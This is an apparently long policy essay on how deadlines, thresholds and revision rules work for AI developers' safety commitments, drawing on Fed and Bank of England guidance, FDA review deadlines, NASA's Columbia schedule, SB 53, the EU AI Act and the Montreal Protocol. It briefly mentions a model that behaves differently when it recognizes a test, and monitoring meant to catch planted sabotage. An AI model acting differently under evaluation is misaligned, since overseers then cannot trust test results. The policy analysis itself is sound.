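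Suppose, again with invented numbers, that meeting a deadline costs a manufacturer 10, and missing it costs 50, or nothing if the government grants an extension. If all its competitors are also behind, the manufacturer puts the chance of an extension at 90 per cent. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 50 = 5, less than the 10 it costs to meet the deadline. If one competitor is clearly going to succeed, the chance of an extension might fall to 50 per cent. The expected cost of doing nothing would then be 0.5 × 50 = 25, so the manufacturer does the work.

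In a war, a firm exit date can reward an enemy for holding out, whereas a firm deadline for technical progress removes the reward for delay. The Taliban benefited because the Americans kept to their decision to leave. A car maker that had fallen behind gained from delay only when the government postponed the deadline.

A government can make a technical deadline more believable by applying it on a small scale first. It could have enforced a rule for California without stopping car production everywhere, and a single manufacturer that complied there would have undermined the others' claim that compliance was impossible. Regulators can also ask independent suppliers what is feasible, since a supplier selling a product has the opposite bias from a company reluctant to buy it.

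### Who reacts to a date in AI?

Nobody appears to have compared AI safety frameworks with war timetables in print, so critics have not yet tested the application to AI that follows.

The if-then commitments that Karnofsky describes resemble a military withdrawal based on conditions, because both depend on an event instead of a date. But announcing how a developer will respond to a dangerous model does not make the model dangerous sooner, so the developer has less reason than an army to hide its plans. A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test is a partial exception.

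People still react to a deadline, starting with the developer's own staff. A company that must finish its security work by a certain day may do the easy parts and declare the goal met, much as Afghan police recruits were counted as "trained" after two weeks. Anthropic's July 2027 security goal covers only "a strong majority" of the planned improvements, so if the company leaves the hardest ones until last, it could meet the goal and still be vulnerable to the attackers it fears most. Publishing a list of the essential improvements would make that harder, though Anthropic would have to describe them in general terms to avoid helping attackers.

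A developer that sets its own deadline can also extend it. The car makers at least had to persuade the EPA to extend theirs, whereas Anthropic postponed its goal for a secure research network on its own authority. Anthropic had good reasons for the delay, as did some of the car makers.

Karnofsky also claims infeasibility when he argues that protection against state-backed attackers would have required a long pause. The history of the Clean Air Act is a reason to check such a claim, but it does not show that it is false. Car makers overstated the danger to their business, but they did need more time to meet the full limits. Independent security engineers could examine what Anthropic would have to build and how long that would take. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to arrange this.

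The threat to enforce a deadline is also more believable for an AI safeguard than it was for cars, because a regulator can block one unsafe model without shutting down an industry. The developer can keep selling its older models while it catches up. The threat is less believable if all the leading developers are unready at once, or if the government badly wants the new model itself.

### Which promises can a rival exploit?

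A rival can exploit a promise if knowing about it lets the rival gain at the expense of the developer or the public. Many promises don't allow this. For example, a rival might learn something from Anthropic's Risk Reports, but it gains almost nothing from knowing when the next one is due.

A pause in training differs from a war because the developer that pauses can lose its lead. If the leading company stops training for six weeks, a rival that is six weeks behind catches up by working at its usual pace, whether or not it knows how long the pause will last. Knowing the end date helps the rival only slightly, for example in timing a product launch or making job offers to frustrated engineers. The rival also loses nothing by waiting out the pause, because it can carry on with its ordinary business. Trump's argument for secrecy is therefore weak here. A developer concerned about its lead should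 worry more about the length of a pause than about publishing its end date.

The waiting game fits better when a company pauses to persuade others to join it. If it says it will resume in six weeks whatever happens, its rivals can just wait. Promising to stay paused until they adopt the same safeguards could be even worse, because a rival could then prolong the pause by doing nothing and would gain from every extra week. A better promise would be to pause for six weeks and extend the pause only if others join.

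Promises that depend on competitors' progress have a similar weakness. Anthropic's appendix on competitors, for instance, requires it to delay a highly capable model in some cases when it is clearly ahead, so a rival could prolong the delay by hiding its own progress. A rival would have much less influence over the delay if Anthropic promised instead to wait until an outside evaluator had approved its safeguards.

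| Promise | How others could react | Can they exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report every six months | Competitors read it | Hardly |
| Test every new model before release | Competitors have little to react to | Hardly |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model in research | Competitors gain a few days at most | Slightly |
| Pause training until a published date | Competitors plan launches and hiring around it | Somewhat |
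| Pause until competitors adopt the same safeguards | Competitors prolong the pause by refusing | Yes |
| Repair a named security weakness by a published date | Thieves attack before the repair | Yes |

States and criminals who want to steal a model are the closest equivalent to an army's enemy. They can read a security deadline and attack before it, but the date alone gives them little help because they already have reason to act before defenses improve. A public description of the weakness would help them much more.

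For promises in the last row, the developer could give the details and the date to an independent evaluator and publish only a general description. The evaluator would report publicly whether the developer finished on time, and could release the details once they no longer helped an attacker. The public would have to trust the evaluator until then, but the developer could not quietly move the date. Most of the other promises in the table can be public from the start, because competitors would learn little they could use.

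## What happened when central banks, drug regulators and NASA set dates and numbers?

Central banks have tied interest rates to dates and to unemployment figures. The US drug regulator has deadlines for its decisions, and NASA once organized its shuttle flights around a single launch date. These dates and numbers caused problems even though none of the agencies faced an enemy who could wait them out.

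### The Federal Reserve replaces a date with a number

By the end of 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had cut its main interest rate almost to zero. It had little room to cut further, but it could still make long-term borrowing cheaper by persuading people that the rate would stay low for years. Central bankers call statements meant to do this forward guidance.

In August 2011 the Fed said it expected economic conditions to justify exceptionally low rates "at least through mid-2013" (Crossing Wall Street, *Today’s Fed Statement*). Swanson and Williams (2014) found in *Measuring the Effect of the Zero Lower Bound on Medium- and Longer-Term Interest Rates* that until then investors had expected near-zero rates to last only a few more quarters. The Fed later moved the date to late 2014, and then to mid-2015.

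Each time the date was extended, people could not tell from the date alone whether the Fed was promising more help for the economy, which would encourage a business to invest, or expecting a longer slump, which would discourage it.

On 12 December 2012 the Federal Reserve replaced the date with a number, saying it expected to keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 per cent. It added two conditions on inflation, one of which was that it projected inflation no more than half a percentage point above its 2 per cent goal. The Fed had never before publicized such a specific economic objective, according to *Fed ties rates to joblessness; 6.5% is target* (Appelbaum, 2012).

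The Fed considered the new thresholds consistent with its earlier date. In Federal Reserve (2012) projections from the same meeting, 13 of 19 officials thought the first rate increase should come in 2015. The unemployment threshold left the expected date much as it was, but people could now work out how that date would move if unemployment fell faster or slower than expected. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, said that when unemployment reached 6.5 per cent the Fed would consider raising rates but might not do so (The Washington Times, 2012).

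Unemployment then fell quickly, partly because some people stopped looking for work and no longer counted as unemployed. In March 2014, with the rate at 6.7 per cent, the Fed dropped the 6.5 per cent threshold and went back to judging a wide range of evidence. Unemployment fell below 6.5 per cent the next month, but the Fed didn't raise rates until December 2015. That was closer to mid-2015, the date the Fed had given before it adopted the threshold, than to the month when unemployment crossed the threshold.

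The guidance influenced what people expected. *The Effects of Policy Guidance on Perceptions of the Fed's Reaction Function* (Femia, Friedman and Sack, 2013) used surveys of the large bond dealers that trade with the Fed, and found that they came to expect the Fed to hold rates down until unemployment was lower than they had previously assumed. The Fed was also buying bonds on a huge scale at the time, so the surveys cannot isolate the effect of a date or a threshold.

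### The Bank of England's 7 per cent threshold

In August 2013 the Bank of England said it would not raise its interest rate from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent. It explained its reasoning in far more detail than most AI developers have for their thresholds.

The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) compares three kinds of promise. Vague wording, such as "for an extended period", would leave the Bank free to respond to events but tell people little. A date would be easy to understand, but almost any change in the economy would make it wrong. If the Bank then moved the date, people might conclude that it had gone back on its word. A threshold tied to the economy would show people what would make the Bank reconsider.

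The Bank also distinguished three things that could happen when a number was reached:

- At a "threshold", the Bank would reconsider its policy but could leave rates alone.
- At a "knockout", the rest of the promise would lapse.
- At a "trigger", in the Bank's narrow sense of the word, it would have to raise rates at once.

The Bank of England made 7 per cent unemployment a threshold and added three knockouts, any of which would end the promise. They applied if the Bank thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5 per cent or higher, if people's expectations of inflation began to drift, or if a separate committee found a serious threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain. The Bank rejected automatic triggers because no single indicator could sum up the economy.

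The choice of indicator mattered too. The Bank considered economic growth, but statisticians often revise the figures. Since 1993 their first estimates had shown annual growth rising above 3 per cent on four occasions, but revisions removed two of these within six months. The latest data showed five such occasions, none of which had appeared in the first estimates. Unemployment figures were steadier, and the public understood them. A threshold for the speed of AI research has the same weakness as one for economic growth, since METR's estimate for Anthropic rose when METR added more models.

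Unemployment was 7.8 per cent at the time, and the Bank of England's staff had an uncertain estimate that the economy could sustain a rate of 6.5 per cent in the medium term. The Bank chose 7 per cent as its threshold because it lay between the two. According to the commentary *Forward Guidance Isn't What It Used to Be* (2014), this phase of the policy was supposed to last three years but ended after six months.

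The Bank had expected workers' productivity to improve as the economy recovered, but firms met rising demand by hiring instead. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose unemployment starts at 7.8 per cent, and over a year output grows by 2.5 per cent and the labor force by 0.5 per cent. If each worker produces 2 per cent more, employment has to grow by only about 0.5 per cent, and unemployment stays at 7.8 per cent. If productivity does not improve, employment has to grow by 2.5 per cent, and unemployment falls to about 6 per cent.

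The Bank's 2013 paper included a table of cases in which weak productivity could bring unemployment down to the threshold sooner. In those cases, the Bank expected the economy to be running out of spare capacity, so an earlier rate increase might be right. But when unemployment neared 7 per cent earlier than expected, the Bank judged that there was still spare capacity, mostly in the labor market, and inflation had returned to its 2 per cent target, according to the Bank's overview quoted in beSpacific's *Bank of England* (2014).

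In February 2014 the Bank announced new guidance, saying it would try to use up the spare capacity within two to three years. Johnstone (2014) reported in *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance* that analysts found this confusing. In *Carney's forward guidance replaced by traditional policymaking*, the economist George Buckley described it as a return to the Bank's older way of making decisions. According to International Business Times (2014), the Bank thought the first phase had given businesses confidence that rates would not rise too soon, but this is the Bank's assessment of its own policy.

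| Guidance | Earliest point for a rate increase | When that point came | First rate increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, August 2011 | Mid-2013 | The Fed postponed it twice | December 2015 |
| Federal Reserve, December 2012 | Unemployment of 6.5 per cent | April 2014, after the Fed had dropped the number | December 2015 |
| Bank of England, August 2013 | Unemployment of 7 per cent | February 2014 | November 2017 |

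Both banks kept their promises, which were only to keep rates low until a certain point. An automatic trigger would have forced the Bank of England to raise rates more than three years before it thought an increase was justified. The Bank had designed its threshold only to prompt another look at the evidence, and it did. But people who had treated 7 per cent as a forecast of higher rates had to learn a new and vaguer rule within months.

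### Deadlines for approving drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted goals for how quickly it would decide. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. No law required it to meet these goals, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

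In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared the timing of drug approvals before and after the 1992 law. They found that after the law, approvals began to cluster in the weeks just before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, compared with other drugs | 95 per cent confidence interval |
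|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The manufacturer dropped at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because regulators rarely withdraw drugs. If they eventually withdrew 1 per cent of other drugs, for example, the central estimate would imply that they withdrew about 5 per cent of those approved just before a deadline, and the interval would run from 1.3 to 22 per cent.

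Difficult cases could explain part of the pattern, because reviewers can approve a plainly safe drug early but may need until the deadline to decide on a doubtful one. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have had at least as many problems as those approved just before it, since the hardest cases would take longest. They had fewer, which fits the idea that extra time helped reviewers. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that approving so many drugs just before the deadline might have unintended consequences for safety.

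FDA economists disputed the finding in a letter to the same journal, arguing that the agency's own records did not support it. Carpenter and colleagues stood by their conclusion, and Carpenter reported a similar pattern in a later study with other colleagues. The bunching is easier to establish than the exact increase in risk, which is estimated from a handful of withdrawals.

The deadlines may have been worthwhile even if they lowered the quality of some decisions. Patients got useful drugs sooner, and the study did not compare that benefit with the harm. The FDA could meet a deadline without approving a doubtful drug, because refusing it or asking for more evidence also counted as a decision. The danger was that reviewers would settle a hard question in the drug's favor because time was running out.

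### NASA's date for the space station

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing, making a hole that let in superheated air during the return. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board investigated for nearly seven months with about 120 investigators, according to its *Report Synopsis*. The Board gave as much weight to NASA's organization as to the foam.

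Part of the problem was the date NASA had set for a different flight, which was to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA needed to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the date had been realistic when NASA approved it in 2001, and that managers had assumed they could postpone it if necessary.

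Then technical problems grounded the shuttles, but NASA kept the date. By late summer 2002, meeting it would have required ten launches in less than 16 months. Managers cut back some tests, ran more tasks in parallel and planned for staff to work through the holidays. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch. In December the managers estimated that Node 2 would probably launch between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but the official target stayed at 19 February.

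The same part of the tank had already shed foam in October 2002, two flights before Columbia's. Under NASA's rules, if a problem was classified as an "In-Flight Anomaly", staff had to solve it or show that it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had classified every earlier loss of foam it knew of from that spot as an anomaly of this kind. But managers gave the October loss a lesser classification, which let the shuttles keep flying while engineers looked for the cause.

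NASA had scheduled the next launch for 10 November, but the engineers' report was not due until 5 December. Managers later postponed the report until after Columbia's return. NASA twice put the launch schedule ahead of the deadline for the safety work, while keeping the date for Node 2 fixed.

The managers' evidence was also poor. NASA's safety office put the chance of losing no foam from that area on the next flight at 99 per cent. The board later found that foam had come off there on about 10 per cent of flights. The schedule was not entirely to blame, since NASA had accepted foam damage for two decades before anyone chose the Node 2 date. Earlier managers had also closed anomalies on weak grounds, for instance by repairing the shuttle's tiles without dealing with the foam that had damaged them.

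The board concluded only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. According to Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, Harold Gehman, who led the inquiry, found that every manager denied any schedule pressure, while every ordinary worker reported a lot of it. The board sided with the workers. It wanted NASA to re-examine its deadlines regularly and make sure that any extra risk was understood and acceptable, but it did not recommend giving up deadlines.

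### Where AI developers differ

Government statisticians produced the unemployment figure, so the Bank of England could not change it by measuring it differently. AI developers, by contrast, mostly test their own models, and NASA's treatment of the foam shows what can happen when the same managers apply a rule and bear the consequences of obeying it. The anomaly rule was an if-then commitment with no date. Managers could avoid it without repealing it by deciding that it did not apply. Karnofsky worried about the same problem with strict capability thresholds.

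Reaching a threshold early is also more serious for a developer than it was for the Bank. When unemployment fell sooner than expected, the Bank only had to meet and reconsider. A developer that expected a dangerous ability in three years and saw it in six months might have no safeguard ready, so promising to reconsider would not be enough. It would need to say what it will do in the meantime, such as withholding the model until it has finished reconsidering. The Bank could also reverse a mistaken rate decision, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are stolen.

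Forward guidance also works by changing what people expect. A central bank can lower long-term interest rates just by making a believable promise, whereas a promise of better security doesn't protect anything until engineers have done the work. The central banks' experience is therefore useful evidence on how to word a threshold and when to revise it, but it provides little evidence on whether a threshold makes anyone build a safeguard.

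Congress set the drug deadlines because it wanted a cautious regulator to decide faster on other companies' products. AI developers rarely have that problem. A developer already wants to release its own model, so a deadline for finishing its safety review would add to the existing pressure to release. Anthropic gave up quarterly testing for a similar reason. Nobody could repeat Carpenter's study on AI, because developers release too few frontier models for a reliable comparison.

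NASA's date was a production target, so its closest counterpart in AI is a planned release date, or OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028. NASA's experience is therefore poor evidence against setting dates for safety work. Requiring engineers to start investigating lost foam within a week would not have rushed their conclusions, as long as the next launch had to wait for those conclusions. An AI developer could similarly promise to begin testing within a week of finishing a model's training, and leave the release date open until the testers reach their conclusions.

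## Who can make a commitment binding, and who may change it?

A developer that promises to test each new model within a week can drop the promise a month later unless someone else can impose consequences. Directors, regulators, courts and customers all have some power to do so, but most of them leave the developer free to rewrite its own thresholds. A company can therefore fully obey the law while changing the point at which it has to act.

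### Inside the company

Anthropic's board approves changes to its safety policy, but directors also answer to shareholders who want the company to grow. Anthropic introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a counterweight. It described five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who would eventually choose a majority of the board. The trustees could replace directors who weakened the policy, but that would be a slow way to correct a single bad decision. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

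The Trust has more direct powers over outside review. Since April 2026 it has been able to request a review and veto the reviewer, which prevents Anthropic from picking a friendly one. But Anthropic can still release the model even if the review is critical.

Both the board and the Trust depend on others to tell them when something has gone wrong. In March 2026 Anthropic published updated rules for staff who report violations of the policy. The update added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help employees who are unsure and don't want to accuse a colleague. Reports still stay inside the company unless the law protects staff who take them elsewhere.

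### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

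The 30 days begin when the developer makes the change. The developer could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model under the new rule the next day and explain the change weeks later.

The law is stricter about accidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and in some cases within 24 hours, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by the law firm ZwillGen. The developer also may not stop certain employees from disclosing what they have reasonable cause to believe is a danger to the public or a violation of the law.

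Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. A California Legislature analysis lists the changes, which included removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement that developers publish risk assessments for models they use only internally. Developers instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Automated AI research happens inside companies, so the public may learn less about it than about other dangers, even though it is one of those that worry developers most.

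A $1 million fine equals about nine minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $60 billion a year. The original maximum would have equaled about an hour and a half of revenue. A developer could face several fines, depending on how courts count violations, but they would be unlikely to add up to much compared with the profit from releasing a frontier model on time. The law probably has more effect by forcing a developer to explain itself to California's attorney general and to the public, which can read the framework.

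New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York modeled the final version closely on California's law, but developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the fine can rise to $3 million after a first violation. Illinois' Senate Bill 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework without relying on the company's word, but a company that wrote an undemanding framework could pass the audit easily.

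### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has much larger penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $60 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

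A Code of Practice describes how developers can meet these duties. *AI Act Documents*, written by the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter, stresses that the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they put the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

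The Code also requires a forecast. Signatories divide each systemic risk into tiers and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. A signatory can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. METR (2025) included a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" in a template framework based mainly on the Code.

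A signatory does not break the Code if its forecast turns out to be wrong, so the forecast is not a dated commitment. It could still expose a bad plan. If a company expects to reach the next tier in 6 to 12 months and its security work will take 18 months, the AI Office can see the problem long before the model exists.

Signatories set their own tiers and can revise them, but they must give the AI Office each new version of the framework and explain the changes. The Commission can decide that the revised framework does not meet the Act's requirements. This gives the EU the strictest written rules of these jurisdictions. Their main weakness is that the Act applies to models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

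### One framework for the law and another for the company

Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for Senate Bill 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document, a practice Zvi criticized. OpenAI similarly has a governance framework for regulators and a Preparedness Framework for its own decisions.

When a company keeps two documents, how binding a promise is depends partly on which one contains it. California can fine a developer for departing from the framework it published under the law. If Anthropic's promise to delay a model in certain competitive situations appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the attorney general may have no power to enforce it under that rule, and Anthropic could revise it without giving California its reasons. A company can still have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. California and the EU define risks in their own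 terms, and lawyers will want a legal filing to contain only promises the company is sure it can keep.

The separation is not complete, because the law also bans false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could break that rule if it claimed to follow its voluntary policy but did not. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

California could require each developer to publish a list of the promises that appear in one document but not the other. Making both documents enforceable would be riskier, because a developer might then delete anything ambitious from its voluntary policy.

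### When a broken promise is deception

American consumer-protection law applies to companies' promises even when no AI law requires them to make those promises. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

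Suppose a developer tells customers, "We release a model only after an outside laboratory has approved its safeguards," and then releases one without approval. The FTC would have a good case, particularly if business customers chose the product because of that statement. Its case would be weak against a developer that said it aimed to finish its security work by July but finished in October, unless the developer had never intended to try.

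Revisions are harder to judge. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out its customers' personal information, then changed its policy and applied the new one to information it had already collected. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI company that openly changes its threshold for future models is not applying new terms to something its customers have already handed over. If the company stated from the start that it may revise the policy, a reasonable customer has also had some warning.

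A first case usually ends in an order about the company's future behavior. In 2012 the FTC finalized such an order against Facebook over broken privacy promises. In 2019 it found that Facebook had violated the order and imposed a $5 billion penalty. A similar order against an AI developer could turn a voluntary promise into a lasting legal duty backed by large fines.

But the FTC can hold a company only to what it said, so the company that promises the most takes the greatest legal risk. It can protect itself by writing "we may consider" instead of "we will". Laws that require developers to publish a framework limit this problem, because the developer at least can't choose to say nothing. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, investors can also sue over false statements that affect the value of their shares.

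### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord includes no deadlines or penalties and is not legally binding.

The signatures may still have some effect. A company that wants government contracts has a reason not to embarrass the president, and Amodei says the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators. But there is no specific date after which a signatory would be late.

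| Source of force | What it requires | Shortest time limit | Penalty | Can the developer change its own thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Reports and some outside reviews | 30 days to analyze a significantly greater internal risk | Damage to its reputation; trustees may replace directors | Yes, with board approval |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that the developer follows | 24 hours for the most urgent incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, with reasons within 30 days |
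| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A similar framework | 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | 2 days for the most serious disruptions | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | Yes, but the Commission may reject the result |
| FTC Act | No deceptive claims | None | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Yes, if it does so openly |
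| White House accord | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | None | None | Yes |

### Rules for changing a threshold

A contract or a law could include any of several rules between letting nobody change a threshold and letting the developer change it alone.

Advance notice is the mildest option. A developer could promise to publish each change and its reasons 60 days before the change takes effect, and to apply the old threshold to any model it finishes in the meantime. Employees, evaluators and regulators could then object beforehand. California's rule would need only a small amendment to work this way. Notice would not stop a company determined to change a threshold, but it would prevent the company from doing so the week before a release.

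A stronger rule would let a developer tighten a threshold freely but require outside approval to loosen it. In the earlier example, a fixed threshold had an expected loss of 4, while one the developer could revise alone had an expected loss of 1 + 10q, where q was the probability of a self-serving change.

Now suppose that an outside body must approve each change, and that it stops 80 per cent of self-serving changes but also refuses 20 per cent of honest ones. Honest revisions had reduced the probability of a mistaken threshold from 0.4 to 0.1, so refusing 20 per cent of them raises that probability to 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16. The expected loss is then 1.6 + 2q. If the industry has captured the outside body, so that it stops only 20 per cent of self-serving changes, the expected loss is 1.6 + 8q.

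| Who can revise the threshold (invented numbers) | Expected loss | If q is 0.1 | If q is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The developer alone | 1 + 10q | 2 | 6 |
| The developer, with independent approval | 1.6 + 2q | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| The developer, with approval from a captured body | 1.6 + 8q | 2.4 | 5.6 |

Independent approval does best in both cases. With these numbers, approval from a captured body never does better than both a fixed threshold and one that the developer revises alone. Letting the developer tighten the threshold without permission improves the result further, because the outside body can't block an honest change that makes the rule safer.

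Somebody also has to decide whether a change loosens the rule. Anthropic's new weapons threshold of May 2026, for example, was stricter in one respect and looser in another. A simple solution is to require approval if any model or hypothetical test case crosses the old threshold but not the new one, even if others cross only the new one.

Automatic expiry forces people to reconsider a rule even if they don't agree that it is wrong. Its effect depends on what happens by default when time runs out. A developer that opposes a threshold only has to wait for it to expire. But if permission to use a model expires after 12 months, the developer must show again that the safeguards work or stop using the model. An agency's power to extend a waiting period also favors caution.

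### How the Montreal Protocol changes its numbers

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, combined dates, numbers and a procedure for correcting both. It originally required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, a group of ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the countries agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved that deadline up to 1996.

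Article 2 of the treaty lets its members adjust the limits on chemicals that it already covers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Members consider the latest assessment of the science, technology and economics, which expert panels prepare at least every four years.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all members at least six months before they meet.
3. Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones.
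4. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary formally notifies them.

Suppose 100 developing and 50 developed countries vote. A proposal needs 100 votes in all, including a majority of each group. It fails with 76 votes from developing countries and 24 from developed ones, because 24 is not a majority of 50, but passes with 74 and 26. Neither group can impose new limits on the other, and no single country can block a proposal.

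Adding a new chemical is harder because it takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members can thus change the treaty's numbers fairly quickly, but changing its scope needs each government's consent. When a limit caused real hardship, members could also approve limited exemptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, while keeping the date for everyone else.

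An AI law could divide its rules in the same way. Congress would decide which dangers the thresholds cover, and an agency would adjust the thresholds after regular scientific reviews and six months' notice. If developers had a formal vote, a rule like the Protocol's could require separate majorities of companies and independent experts, so that companies could not loosen a threshold by themselves. Six months would be too long to wait in an emergency, so the agency would also need the power to tighten a threshold immediately for a limited period.

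The Montreal Protocol is a limited precedent for AI. Governments can count tonnes of a chemical far more reliably than they can measure a model's abilities, and manufacturers had begun to develop substitutes for CFCs. The treaty also gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in these chemicals with those that stayed outside it. An American AI law would give Chinese developers no similar reason to comply unless the government created one.

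California has the scientific half of such a system. From 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, according to another California Legislature analysis, but the legislature has to act on the advice. Letting an agency make the changes itself is not simple either. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that rules defined by a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date, and that a regulator may struggle to update them. The paper proposes deciding coverage by company instead, as American law often does in finance and insurance. That would settle who has to obey the rules without a new dispute over each model, but an agency would still need some way to decide when a model required stronger safeguards.

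### Amodei's proposal for an agency

Amodei's outline of 30 November 2026 would give that decision to the federal government. He proposed five principles, which cover the waiting period, risk assessments, testing, evaluators and pace.

Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. They would also disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed private organizations would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would try to break the security around the models' weights.

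Dario Amodei's proposal would require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators. They could come from the government or from government-licensed private bodies, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed summary. Amodei models this on bank supervision, in which examiners work closely with a bank throughout the year rather than waiting for it to fail.

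Amodei's last principle is the closest to a binding capability threshold. A qualified agency would set the thresholds and the safety and security requirements for models that cross them. If a model became too capable without a matching improvement in safeguards, the agency could block its training or use without having to show that it posed an imminent danger. Amodei suggests CAISSI, a body within the government's standards institute, for this role.

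In an invented example, the agency might set a threshold at a model's ability to complete half of a set of research projects that would each take a skilled person a month. To go beyond it, a company would have to show that its security could withstand a state-backed attack and that its monitoring caught 99 per cent of planted sabotage attempts. A company with poor monitoring would have to stop at the threshold, even if a competitor with an equally capable model and better monitoring could continue.

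Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power. His September essay had already described checkpoints at which a model would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could advance. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that he thought companies could get around limits on the computing power used for training more easily than they could get around assessments of a model's behavior.

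The outline includes no values for the thresholds, Diario TI notes, so the agency would face all the measurement problems that companies face now. Its one advantage would be that it would not lose revenue by finding that a model had crossed a threshold. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review but otherwise lets the company decide what to do next. Under Amodei's last principle, the agency could have stopped the next training run until the safeguards improved.

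Amodei wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so states could go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. If a threshold turned out to be too lenient, a company could not defend itself merely by showing that its model had stayed below it.

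### What Anthropic asked for earlier

Anthropic's earlier proposals were narrower. In June it published a framework for developers that used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that regulators would review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capability. Developers would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect.

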